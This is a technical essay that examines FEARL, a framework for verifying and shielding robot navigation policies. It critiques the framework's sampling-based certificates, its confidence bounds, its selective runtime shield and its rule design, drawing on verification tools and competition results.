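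People who write such rules by hand will probably miss some unsafe states. Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of their handwritten rules applied each time a robot in training got into an unsafe state. The average was below one, so some of those states fell under no rule. They addressed this by automatically generating an additional rule around each new unsafe state, but this fills only the gaps that the robot encounters.

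### A permitted step is not the same as no collision

In the terms used in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, FEARL's indoor rules are step-wise properties. Each concerns only the network and a single decision, and forbids a particular action in particular sensor states. People naturally describe these rules as collision avoidance, but "the robot never collides" is a multi-step property. It requires that, for every permitted starting state s₀ and every later time t, the state s_t is not a collision. Whether this holds depends on the network and also on how the robot moves, where the obstacles are and what they do.

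Neither statement implies the other. An indoor robot that drives forward with a wall 0.2 metres from its rangefinder breaks rule 3, but the step covers only about six centimetres, so the robot may well stop short of the wall. In the chair leg example, the robot obeys every rule and still hits something.

An obstacle can also be invisible to the safety module. Corsi and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 work on shielding that an object may sit between two laser rays, so a robot can meet every requirement and still collide. At a distance of 0.2 metres, FEARL's rays are about six centimetres apart, far enough to miss a chair leg. On the physical robot, this gap is mostly a design choice. Its rangefinder takes 1,080 readings around the full circle, but Corsi and colleagues typically average about five neighbouring readings for each of the 11 rays and discard roughly 90% of the readings from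 the front half. Passing on the shortest reading in each 18-degree sector would make thin objects visible without changing the number of inputs. The rules would then also have to react to a single short distance.

A step-wise rule is sometimes enough to guarantee the larger property, as it is at Playground's edges. The disc can't move right once s_x reaches 0.9, and a single step adds only about 0.01, so a disc that starts in the middle can never get past about 0.91. This argument works because the movement is exact, the edges don't move and the position reading covers everything relevant. Indoors, the safety module has 11 distances and no map, so the rules alone don't support a comparable argument.

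Researchers still use step-wise rules because checking them doesn't require a model of the room. Marzari and colleagues say that the tools for these checks are the most mature in the field, and that multi-step verification takes far more computation.

Checking a system's commands one at a time can miss dangers that develop over a whole flight. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one version uses 45 neural networks to issue turn commands. Most research on these networks had checked step-wise rules, such as the rule that the system must command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole flights. Even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flew in a straight line, they found flights in which the two aircraft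 came within 500 feet of each other. The search usually took less than a minute of computing. In one flight, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back.

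## Checking the rule for every context

A hundred test runs without a collision are weak evidence that a network obeys a safety rule everywhere. In the 2024 shielding paper by Corsi and colleagues, five policies that had passed such a test still had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% when run without a shield. If those rates are shares of runs, even the worst policy had a better than even chance of finishing 100 runs without a collision. At 95% confidence, 100 collision-free runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

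A longer test would lower that figure, but it would still cover only the contexts the perception module happened to send. Checking the others requires searching the safety module's inputs directly, either with an exact verifier or with a sampling tool, which tries many random inputs and gives a statistical certificate. FEARL's published results all come from sampling, so they are weaker than the paper's phrase "provably safe" suggests.

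### Exact verification

For each on-off combination of a network's ReLU units, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether any input in the range breaks the rule. Marabou, the exact verifier in the 2024 work, searches through these combinations and passes the linear problems to a commercial solver. It is sound and complete, meaning it never verifies a false rule and, given enough time, always reaches an answer.

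The number of cases can explode, so other tools try to avoid most of them by calculating bounds. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A made-up fragment of a network shows the idea. Let a context number z lie between −1 and 1, and let the robot drive forward whenever

m = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) − 1.2

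is positive. Each ReLU term can reach 1, so the crudest bound is m ≤ 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which proves nothing. But the two terms can't both reach 1 for the same z. One way to use this is to split the problem. If z is zero or more, the second term vanishes and m = z − 1.2, which is at most −0.2. The case of negative z gives the same limit, so the robot never drives forward.

The verifier can get the same answer without splitting into cases by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, z cancels and leaves 1, so m ≤ 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. α,β-CROWN carries lines like these through a network layer by layer and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still inconclusive, the tool splits the problem into cases and recalculates.

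To check a rule for every context, the verifier treats the context numbers like any other inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. For FEARL's third indoor rule and the SmolVLA version, it searches for 27 numbers that make Forward the top-scoring action: three front distances between 0 and 0.2 metres, eight other distances between 0 and 3 metres, and 16 context numbers between −1 and 1.

Ordinary training nearly always leaves some counterexamples, so a yes-or-no check would usually return "no", even for a module that obeys the rule on 99.9% of the region. An engineer who wants to keep the network anyway needs a map of where it is safe, so that a shield can cover the rest.

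### How ε-ProVe draws the map

ε-ProVe, the sampling tool that FEARL extends, builds such a map from boxes. It first adds an output to the network that is positive when the chosen action is allowed and negative when it is forbidden. Then it takes a box of inputs, draws n random points inside it and runs the network on each. If every result is positive, it marks the box safe. If every result is negative, it marks the box unsafe. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two and tests each part with fresh points. Boxes that are still mixed at the limit on splitting stay uncertified, which errs on the side of caution.

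The earlier toy module with too much weight on its context breaks its rule in a small triangle in one corner of the dangerous region. About 109 of 3,500 random points would land in the triangle, so ε-ProVe would split the region. Suppose it halves the range of z. One half contains no violations, so the tool marks it safe. It does the same to the remaining part twice more, then halves the range of distances. After these four cuts, it has marked 93.75% of the region safe, and the triangle fills exactly half of the one box that is left. No finite number of boxes can fit the triangle exactly, because its edge runs diagonally. Cutting the last box both ways halves the undecided volume, and so does every further round.

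Where the tool cuts greatly affects its running time. Marzari and colleagues, who introduced ε-ProVe, compared five ways of choosing the cut. On one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the best was to cut where safe points separate most cleanly from unsafe ones, which took 27 seconds and gave 2,462 safe boxes. Cutting a randomly chosen input took more than four minutes and gave over 22,000.

Sampling is attractive because it is fast. Marzari and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on three networks that had only two inputs but the same two hidden layers of 32 units as FEARL's safety module. ε-ProVe finished each in less than half a second, while an exact count of the safe area took more than three hours. For one network, ε-ProVe marked 31.07% of the area safe, and the exact figure was 31.72%. On two larger networks, ε-ProVe marked the whole region safe, and an exact verifier confirmed both results.

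### What FEARL certified

For the simulated robots, Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 points per box and allowed at most 20 successive splits.

| Version | Inputs to the safety module | Certified volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 66 | 99.4% | 22.7 seconds |
| Indoor, custom | 23 | 78.9% | 1,521.6 seconds (25 minutes) |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 27 | 91.2% | 2,690.8 seconds (45 minutes) |
| Outdoor | 131 | 82.7% | 3,271.2 seconds (55 minutes) |

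The work happens once, before the robot moves, so even the longest of these times is no obstacle in practice.

Each certified box contains pairs of a sensor state and a context. The same distances may fall inside a certified box with one context and outside every certified box with another. FEARL therefore doesn't establish that its safety modules obey the rules for every context, as the formula for the rule requires. It certifies some pairs in advance and uses the shield to handle the rest while the robot runs. Even an unusual false context can't bypass this arrangement, because any context the large model can send forms a pair that is either in a certified box or left to the shield.

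It is less clear what the percentages are shares of. Corsi and colleagues describe them as shares of the input domain. If that means the whole domain, the outdoor result of 82.7% could mean that the tool certified as little as 31% of the region where the rules forbid something, because the outdoor rules leave 75% of the sensor space unrestricted. Indoors, this reading is implausible if a rule applies only when all its listed distances are short, because almost the entire space would then be safe by default and 78.9% would be strangely low. The percentages may instead refer only to the regions where a rule applies, which is how Marzari and colleagues use ε-ProVe, and they would then be much more impressive. Corsi and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell which reading is right.

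Some of the uncertified volume is probably safe. Outdoors, the safety module has 131 inputs, and 20 cuts can narrow at most 20 of them, so at least 111 keep their full range in every box. Where safety depends on many context numbers together, the tool can't separate the safe combinations from the unsafe ones, so it leaves the whole box uncertified. The robot then runs some unnecessary shield checks, but this creates no danger.

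### What 99.99% confidence covers

A box that ε-ProVe has marked safe may still contain violations. For FEARL's simulated robots, the stated target is 99.99% confidence that violations occur in at most 0.5% of the certified region. That confidence level reflects the randomness of the sampling, not the probability that the robot acts safely.

Marzari and colleagues base the calculation on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942, and a simple argument leads to the same formula. Suppose more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe. A random point then has a chance below 0.995 of landing in the safe part. The chance that 3,500 independent points all land there is below 0.995^3500, or about 2.4 in 100 million. In general, if n points turn up no violation, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the box is safe is

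1 − R^n.

This covers one box, and each additional box is another chance to be unlucky. For m boxes, with independent samples in each, the confidence that the statement holds for all of them at once is

(1 − R^n)^m.

The tool therefore needs at least log_R(1 − α^(1/m)) points in each box to reach a chosen overall confidence α. Marzari and colleagues found that 3,250 points are enough for 99.9% confidence across up to 10,000 boxes, and they rounded up to 3,500.

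Putting FEARL's settings into the formula gives the following results, which Corsi and colleagues don't report themselves.

| Points per box | Number of boxes | Confidence that every box is at most 0.5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 4,160 | 99.99% |
| 3,500 | 60,000 | 99.86% |
| 3,500 | 1,000,000 | 97.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01% |

So 3,500 points support the stated 99.99% for up to about 4,160 boxes. Corsi and colleagues don't give the number of boxes for FEARL, but it could well be higher than that. In the simpler of the two 2024 benchmarks, the unsafe boxes alone numbered about 60,000 on average.

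Marzari and colleagues count only the boxes the tool returns. A more cautious count would include every box it tests, because each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. Twenty rounds of splitting can produce about two million tests, which would lower the guaranteed confidence to 95%. That is a worst case, and for the simulated robots the 0.5% allowance is a bigger worry than the confidence level.

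The certificate for the physical robot is harder to defend. To save time, Corsi and colleagues cut the sample to 100 points per box. They report that the tool certified 77.1% of the input domain, again with at most 0.5% unsafe, at 97.6% confidence. According to the formula, 100 points give 39% confidence for one box and almost none for ten. Reaching 97.6% for one box would take about 744 points, or raising the unsafe limit from 0.5% to about 3.7% with 100 points.

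The 97.6% figure matches what the formula gives for 3,500 points and a million boxes, so it may belong to a different configuration. Corsi and colleagues may instead have used a bound on the certified region as a whole, which could be tighter than one that has to hold in every box, but the paper doesn't state such a bound. Until someone explains the number, the physical robot's certificate deserves much less trust than the simulated ones.

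### The slivers that sampling misses

Marzari and colleagues showed directly that boxes marked safe can contain violations. They used an exact method to check all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had marked safe for one small network. Of these, 250 were entirely safe, and in the other two, 0.031% and 0.049% of the volume broke the rule. Both figures are far below the permitted 0.5%, so the certificate was correct. But 3,500 random points will miss a violating region of 0.049% about 18% of the time, and running the tool once more wouldn't reliably find it.

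Missed regions that cover only a few hundredths of a percent of contexts can still matter, because a perception module doesn't produce contexts at random. If sunlight on a polished floor makes the large model send a context inside a missed region, the robot may choose the forbidden action every time it approaches an obstacle across that floor.

Long context vectors make the problem worse, because random points rarely reach the extremes. Suppose, in another made-up safety module, that an obstacle is close and the robot drives forward if

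m = −0.5 + 0.01 × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₂₈)

is positive. Each context number has only a tiny influence, and for random contexts the positive and negative values largely cancel. For m to be positive, the sum has to exceed 50. Fewer than one in a trillion random contexts achieve this, so ε-ProVe would mark the box safe on the first attempt, and its certificate would be true with an enormous margin.

But if 64 of the context's numbers are close to 1 and the others are zero, m is about 0.14 and the robot drives into the obstacle. If all 128 are close to 1, m is about 0.78. Such contexts are plausible, because a perception module that has learned strong features may produce many numbers near the limits of tanh. An exact verifier would find the flaw immediately by adding up the weights.

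This shows that a safety module could contain such a flaw and still receive the same certificate, but not that FEARL's modules contain one.

### From volume to violations

Corsi and colleagues recognise that the danger depends on where the robot spends its time, and their Proposition 1 takes this into account. It states that, with the certificate's confidence, the shielded robot's violation rate β satisfies

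β ≤ ρ · d · μ.

Here ρ is the permitted unsafe fraction, 0.005 in FEARL, and μ is the certified share of the input space. The factor d is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of that space. It would be 1 if the robot spread its time evenly over all possible inputs, and 10 if the robot spread its time evenly over a tenth of them.

The proposition assumes a perfect shield, so violations can occur only in small parts of the certified region. Together, these parts make up at most a fraction ρμ of the space, and the robot spends at most a fraction dρμ of its time in them.

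For the custom indoor version, μ is 0.789. If the robot visited all inputs evenly, d would be 1 and the bound would be 0.005 × 1 × 0.789, or about 0.4% of steps. Real robots don't visit inputs evenly. If this one spent its time evenly in 1% of the input volume, d would be 100 and the bound would rise to about 39%. The actual violation rate could still be zero, but a 39% ceiling is too high to be an acceptable safety guarantee.

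Even 1% of the volume is a high estimate in a space with 23 dimensions. If each input stayed within three quarters of its range, the robot would use at most 0.13% of the volume, and the bound would be at least 295%. The proposition would then guarantee nothing, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The hand-designed context is an extreme case, because three of its numbers only indicate which region is the target. If those numbers always took one of three fixed patterns, the visited inputs would have no volume, and d would have no upper limit.

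More seriously, d depends on the perception module. To calculate it, an engineer would need to know which contexts the large model sends, how often, and with which distances, including the contexts it sends when it hallucinates. An advantage of FEARL's safety rule was that it didn't require this knowledge. An exact proof keeps that advantage, because if the certified region contains no violations, the robot can't commit one there, however large d is. A sampling certificate again depends on an assumption about the large model's behaviour.

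Sampling also weakens the argument that engineers can replace the perception module without repeating the verification, although they can after an exact proof. The statement about volume remains true after sampling, but a new model may produce contexts in different regions, possibly including a small region where the rule fails, which the old model never reached.

### Whether exact tools could close the gap

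The obvious remedy is to map the safe boxes with ε-ProVe and then check each one exactly. Corsi and colleagues did this in 2024, after noting that the sampling result was "not enough to guarantee absolute correctness". If Marabou found a counterexample in a box, they moved that box to the unsafe group. For each of the five policies in the simpler benchmark, sampling took four to eight minutes and the exact checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours.

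Those policies had two hidden layers of 16 units. The networks in the second benchmark had two layers of 32 units, and Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact checks to save time, relying on sampling alone. FEARL's safety modules also have hidden layers of 32 units, and the paper reports no exact checks for them either.

Recent competition results suggest that the exact step is now computationally practical. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 used the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units, compared with 64 in FEARL's safety module. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A second set is closer to FEARL's task because its properties must hold across the whole range of possible states. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved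 all 12 problems.

By a rough count, FEARL's safety modules have between 2,000 and 5,400 weights. Checking each forbidden action separately with an exact verifier would take 32 yes-or-no questions, or 60 if a single short distance is enough to trigger an indoor rule. At the competition's limit of about two minutes per question, the whole set would take at most one to two hours. Where the answer was "no", engineers could then check the boxes one by one, as in 2024.

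The comparison's weak point is that the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and those in the second set have at most six, while FEARL's modules have between 23 and 131. Bounds tend to become looser when many inputs vary over their full range at once. But a network with 64 ReLU units has only 64 on-off choices, however many inputs it has, so current tools could probably settle most of FEARL's rules. Nobody appears to have published an attempt.

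The competition also shows how verification researchers regard answers based on sampling. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox solved 84% of the problems without an error. On a set of image-generating networks, it gave 19 correct answers and two that the organisers judged incorrect. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150, so SobolBox scored −110 on that set.

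Exact tools make mistakes too, because they are complicated programs. The organisers recorded one of more than 3,000 answers from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 94 answers from a tool called NeuralSAT. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof whenever they declare a property true, so that a separate, simpler program can check the result.

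A subtler problem is that many verifiers reason about numbers with unlimited decimal places, whereas the robot's computer rounds after each operation. If Forward and Turn have almost equal scores, the verifier may prove that Turn scores higher while the robot's arithmetic gives Forward the higher score. The same network can also give slightly different outputs on different software, so the competition used one fixed version to judge counterexamples. FEARL could avoid most such cases by requiring every forbidden action to lose by at least a small margin, larger than any plausible rounding error. The verifier would then reject a few safe boxes, which the shield would cover.

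## Checking and replacing actions while the robot runs

Every FEARL safety module has inputs that its certificate doesn't cover, from 0.6% of the input volume in Playground to 22.9% on the physical robot. Corsi and colleagues handle these inputs with verification-guided shielding, from their 2024 paper. At each step, the system looks up the current pair of sensor state and context in the map of certified boxes. If the pair lies inside a box, the robot carries out the safety module's action with no further test. Otherwise, a shield checks the action against the safety rules and replaces it if it breaks one.

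Suppose the three front rays of the indoor robot all read 15 centimetres and the safety module picks Forward. If these distances and the current context lie outside every certified box, the shield applies the third indoor rule, rejects Forward and substitutes a turn. If the same distances fall inside a certified box in a different context, the shield doesn't check the action.

### What selective checking saved in 2024

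The 2024 method was meant to save computing time, because a full shield runs at every step even though most actions need no correction. Corsi and colleagues first tested it in Particle World, a simple task in which a square moves around obstacles. Their shield enforced 1,000 formulas in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. With the full shield, the five policies took 31 to 40 times as long to run as without it, although the shield replaced only 5.3% to 11.0% of their actions. The selective version ran the shield in 29% to 45% of steps, and the policies took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield.

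In Mapless Navigation, a more realistic robot task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. One of these policies needed the shield in only 1.3% of steps but still took 1.6 times as long as with no shield. Most of the extra time presumably went on checking whether each input was in a certified region. This lookup can be slow with tens of thousands of boxes, so Corsi and colleagues merged neighbouring unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but it still checks every unsafe input.

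The multiples are large partly because the baseline is tiny. In Particle World, the baseline is one pass through a network with two layers of 16 units. If that pass takes a tenth of a millisecond, for example, 40 times as long is four milliseconds. FEARL's indoor robot has 250 milliseconds for each decision and also has to run a far larger perception module.

### FEARL with its shield

| Version | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Actions replaced |
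|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations in any simulated environment with the shield on. If each version ran 300 times, the true violation rate for any one could still be as high as about 1%.

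A "violation" in these results seems to mean a collision or an exit from the arena, not a broken rule. Playground had no violations without a shield, yet the shield replaced 0.09% of the disc's actions. Those actions broke a rule but would probably have been harmless, because the rules start to apply about ten steps before the edge.

The loss in success was small in three of the four versions. With 300 runs in each condition, chance could easily produce the drops of 1.8 points in the custom indoor version and 2.4 points outdoors, but it is very unlikely to produce the SmolVLA version's 11.9-point drop.

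### Why the SmolVLA version lost 12 points

It seems odd that replacing about one action in 90 could make so many more runs fail. The collisions that the shield prevented can't explain this, because they affected only 2.7% of runs, and those runs had failed anyway. The shield must have caused failures in runs that would otherwise have reached the goal. In these runs, the safety module would have broken a rule without causing a collision, perhaps by driving forward one six-centimetre step when a wall was 20 centimetres ahead.

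No shielded run ended in a collision, so every failed shielded run must have timed out. Timeouts therefore rose from about 17% of runs to about 32%.

A robot can time out because the policy and the shield keep reversing each other's turns. The policy proposes Forward, and the shield substitutes a left turn. The policy then turns right, back toward the goal, and proposes Forward again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour "chattering" and attributes it to policies that don't account for the filter.

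Researchers from the FEARL group had already seen something similar in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024). They removed the rangefinder readings from a trained navigation policy, which then collided in 78% of runs. A collision shield cut this to zero, but only 40% of runs reached the target. In the rest, the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place raised success to 47%, and having the shield also choose the safe action closest to the one the policy had proposed raised it to 69%. About 1% of runs collided in these last two tests, which Kim and colleagues attribute to obstacles the rangefinder couldn't see. The collision shield lowered the success rate of their four ordinary policies by at most one percentage point, so a shield doesn't always cause this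 problem.

Repeating a blocked action can also hurt performance when there is no shield. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Simulators commonly let such agents slide along a wall after hitting it. When Pham and colleagues made the wall stop the agent instead, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 points. Many agents kept pressing forward. One agent tried to move forward 28,428 times from positions where it had already got stuck, and every attempt failed.

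FEARL's override rate is too low for the simplest version of this explanation, a two-step loop in which the shield replaces every second action. Even if all the replacements in the SmolVLA version fell in the extra timed-out runs, about 15% of the total, a rate of 1.13% would allow at most 39 in each run of 500 steps, or one every 13 steps. Either the robots followed longer loops, or a few replacements left them in positions from which they wandered without needing any more. The second possibility is plausible because a policy trained without a shield has had little practice at recovering from a shield's replacements. Corsi and colleagues don't describe the failed runs, so the cause remains unclear.

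One plausible remedy is to give FEARL's shield, which considers only the current step as the paper describes it, a memory like the one Kim and colleagues used. Another is to let the shield do more than swap one action. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks a risky forward move, turns the agent to the nearest clear heading, takes one step and then returns control. In environments where walls stop the agent, this guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps in five agents and raised their success by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

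A third remedy is to train the policy with the shield already on. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report from simulations and a real drone that this lets a policy learn to account for its filter, and that adding the filter only after training often hurts performance. Oh and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. A policy that learns its task optimally with such a filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy could. FEARL's shield is stricter than this ideal because it forbids some harmless steps. Training with it should still reduce the conflict, but the policy would learn the best behaviour the shield's rules allow, which may be worse than the best safe behaviour.

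### What Propositions 2 and 3 guarantee

Corsi and colleagues give two bounds on how much the shield can interfere. Proposition 2 concerns α, the share of steps that the unshielded policy spends outside the certified region:

α ≤ d · (1 − μ).

As in Proposition 1, μ is the certified share and d is the robot's peak density. The bound means the robot can need the shield often only if the uncertified region is large or the robot spends a lot of time there. It covers every step on which the shield tests an action, including those where the shield doesn't replace the action.

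Proposition 3 turns this into a limit on lost reward. If J is the average total reward of a run without the shield and J′ is the average with it, then

J′ ≥ J − T · d · (1 − μ) · R,

where T is the number of steps in a run and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The reasoning is that the shield can change the robot's behaviour only outside the certified region, and that each change costs at most R.

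Corsi and colleagues' own numbers don't support their claim that this bound explains why shielding does little damage to performance. In the SmolVLA version, 1 − μ is 0.088, T is 500 and R is 1 point. The density d can't be below 1, because the highest density is never lower than the average, so the bound permits a loss of at least 500 × 0.088 = 44 points. An indoor run can't score above 1 point or much below −5, so a limit of 44 points rules out no possible score. To limit the loss to a tenth of a point, the tool would have to certify at least 99.98% of the volume, even if the robot spread its time evenly over all inputs.

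The proof also seems to underestimate how much one change can lower the score. A run that times out instead of succeeding can lose close to 6 points, because it misses the reward for reaching the goal and incurs the penalty for all 500 steps. Replacing R with the full range of possible scores would repair the proof but weaken the bound further.

The certified share doesn't predict which indoor version the shield disrupts more. The SmolVLA version has the smaller uncertified region, 8.8% against 21.1%, but its shield replaced about nine times as many actions and its success fell much further. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement rate also depends on where the robot goes and what it proposes there. To estimate how much a shield will disrupt a policy, an engineer would learn more from a few hundred simulated runs than from the certified share.

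### Eighteen runs on a real robot

Corsi and colleagues also tested FEARL on a physical Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres with three goal regions marked on the floor. This robot had no overhead picture. A language model interpreted the instruction, a tracking device supplied the robot's position and heading, and the rangefinder supplied the distances. The researchers didn't retrain the policy after moving it from simulation.

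With the shield on, the robot succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and had no collisions. With the shield off, it also succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes but collided in five (27.8%). If the shield made no difference, a split in collisions at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence that the shield prevented collisions.

Zero collisions in 18 episodes is much weaker evidence about how safe the shielded robot is. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. A robot that hit something in one run out of seven would be unacceptable in almost any building, and 18 episodes are too few to reliably distinguish it from one that never collides.

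The shield also didn't reduce the number of failed runs. Without it, five runs ended in collisions and two failed in other ways, and with it, seven failed without a collision. Avoiding the collisions is worthwhile, but a person still has to retrieve the robot when a run fails.

The shield "activates" in 7.8% of steps according to the main text, and "intervenes" in them according to the appendix. If the figure counts replaced actions, the shield corrected the real robot about seven times as often as it corrected the worst simulated version. If it counts every step in which the shield tested an action, the rate of replacement is unknown.

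In one failure directly relevant to false context, the tracker reported the wrong position, so the robot's estimate of where it was relative to its goal was wrong. The robot still avoided obstacles throughout, because the shield relies on the rangefinder and not on the tracker. This is only one incident, but it is how the design is supposed to work.

### A shield that never reads the context

FEARL's safety rules mention only the safety-sensor state and the action. A shield can therefore enforce them without knowing anything about the context, the image or the instruction. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the rules allow in sensor state s, and let a be the action that the safety module proposes. An always-on shield carries out

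a, if a is in A(s), and otherwise some other action from A(s).

Either way, the robot's action is in A(s), so the rules hold for every context, hallucinated or not. An ordinary filter gives this guarantee without samples, a confidence level or a verified network, but it requires correct sensor readings, correct shield code and at least one action in A(s).

FEARL's selective shield doesn't have this property. It first looks up the pair (s, z), so the context z helps determine whether the action is checked. If a false context puts the pair in a part of the certified region where the safety module's action breaks the rules, that action reaches the motors unchecked. A hallucination can therefore trigger the certificate's error repeatedly. This risk is harder to dismiss for the physical robot, because its certificate rests on only 100 samples per box.

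The selective shield doesn't disturb the policy any less, either. If the certificate is perfect, the safety module never proposes a forbidden action inside the certified region, so an always-on shield would replace nothing there and the two shields would produce the same behaviour. They differ only where the certificate is wrong, and there the always-on shield blocks a forbidden action that the selective one lets through. The only possible advantage of skipping checks is saving time.

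FEARL's rules are quick to check, so there is hardly any time to save. Indoors, the five rules require 13 comparisons of a distance with 0.2 metres, and if one action is forbidden, the shield has at most two others to try. Checking whether an input lies in a certified box could easily take longer. ε-ProVe makes up to 20 successive cuts, so even an efficient lookup that follows them one by one may need 20 comparisons. Corsi and colleagues claim a saving only where the lookup takes less computation than the shield, and they report no running times for either in FEARL.

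Even much more complicated checks take little time compared with a large model. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) used a laptop to run a shield for a robot arm. At every step, the shield took about 2 milliseconds to solve a small optimisation problem that kept five parts of the arm away from a hazard. A call to the VLA produced ten actions and took 177 milliseconds, even after they had nearly halved that time. Checking all ten actions therefore added about 20 milliseconds, or a ninth of the model's own time. Pham and colleagues' guard took 8.5 milliseconds per step.

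Two of these systems also show that a check can work without access to the policy's reasoning. The collision shield in Kim and colleagues stopped every collision, even for the policy that had lost its rangefinder readings. The guard in Pham and colleagues used only depth measurements and the agent's own movements, and it worked with the same settings on five agents of three different designs. Pham and colleagues had first tried to predict collisions from the agents' own scores for their options, but these were unreliable. On their main benchmark, the best such signal ranked a decision that led to a collision as riskier than a harmless one 67% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% for depth measurements and 50% for guessing. Their guard offers no formal guarantee because depth can miss a boundary and the guard deliberately lets some flagged moves through to avoid trapping the agent.

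### The case for certifying anyway

Corsi and colleagues answer the argument for constant checking by treating verification as the main goal and the shield as a fallback. From the certificate, engineers can learn before deployment which situations the policy already handles safely, and therefore where the robot's behaviour may be altered, whereas a shield alone only corrects mistakes as they happen. Corsi and colleagues also point out that a safe replacement action may be a poor choice for the task, so a policy that rarely needs one is better.

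This justifies computing the map, but not skipping checks while the robot runs. An engineer could retrain the safety module on the weaknesses found in the uncertified boxes, then deploy it behind an always-on shield. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. They use the same kind of sampling to find unsafe regions in advance, then test every action at run time against both those regions and the obstacles that the sensors detect. They note that mistaking a safe area for an unsafe one is acceptable, but that the opposite mistake would compromise safety. A selective shield risks that second mistake wherever it skips a check.

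Selective shielding makes more sense when the check is slow. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built a shield that adapts as a robot discovers new obstacles, and each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Kim and colleagues' shield has to search for a safe combination of speed and rotation, and they list its computing time as an open problem. A robot with such a shield may be unable to check every action in time. It could then save time, without weakening the guarantee, by skipping the check in boxes that an exact verifier has proved safe. Skipping it in boxes that have only passed a sampling test would be less safe.

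For simple rules like FEARL's, however, the always-on argument applies equally to proposals from an undivided VLA with a fixed list of actions. The rules would hold without a separate safety module, a bounded context or a certificate. The split might still produce a policy that proposes fewer forbidden actions and finishes more of its tasks, since the safety module receives the distances and the goal together. Testing that would require running an undivided model with the same sensors and training behind the same shield, which Corsi and colleagues don't report doing.

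## From a safe next action to a safe future

A shield can keep a robot within its rules only if the rules leave at least one action open in every situation. FEARL's indoor rules leave none open when obstacles are close on both sides. Rule 1 then forbids turning left and driving forward, and rule 5 forbids turning right and driving forward. Those are the indoor robot's only three actions, so every action breaks a rule.

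### How the indoor robot runs out of actions

This can happen at an ordinary wall, not only in a narrow gap. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall at distance w. A ray at angle θ from straight ahead measures w/cos θ, so the rays 36 degrees to either side measure 0.2 metres or less once w falls below about 16 centimetres. Rule 2 then forbids turning left, rule 4 forbids turning right, and both forbid driving forward.

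The robot can reach this position by a permitted step. If a rule applies only when all its listed rays are short, rule 3 forbids Forward at 19 centimetres or less from the wall, so the robot may still drive forward at 20 centimetres. That step moves it about 6 centimetres, to 14 centimetres from the wall, where no action is permitted. If one short ray is enough to trigger a rule, the same thing happens from 21 centimetres. This follows from the published rules and step size, though Corsi and colleagues don't discuss it.

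They also don't state what the shield does when no safe action exists. It might stop the robot, although stopping isn't among the three actions, or it might let a forbidden action through. Their shielded simulations had no collisions, so either the robots rarely got into this situation or the shield's response was harmless. Turning on the spot 14 centimetres from a wall may be safe, depending on the robot's shape.

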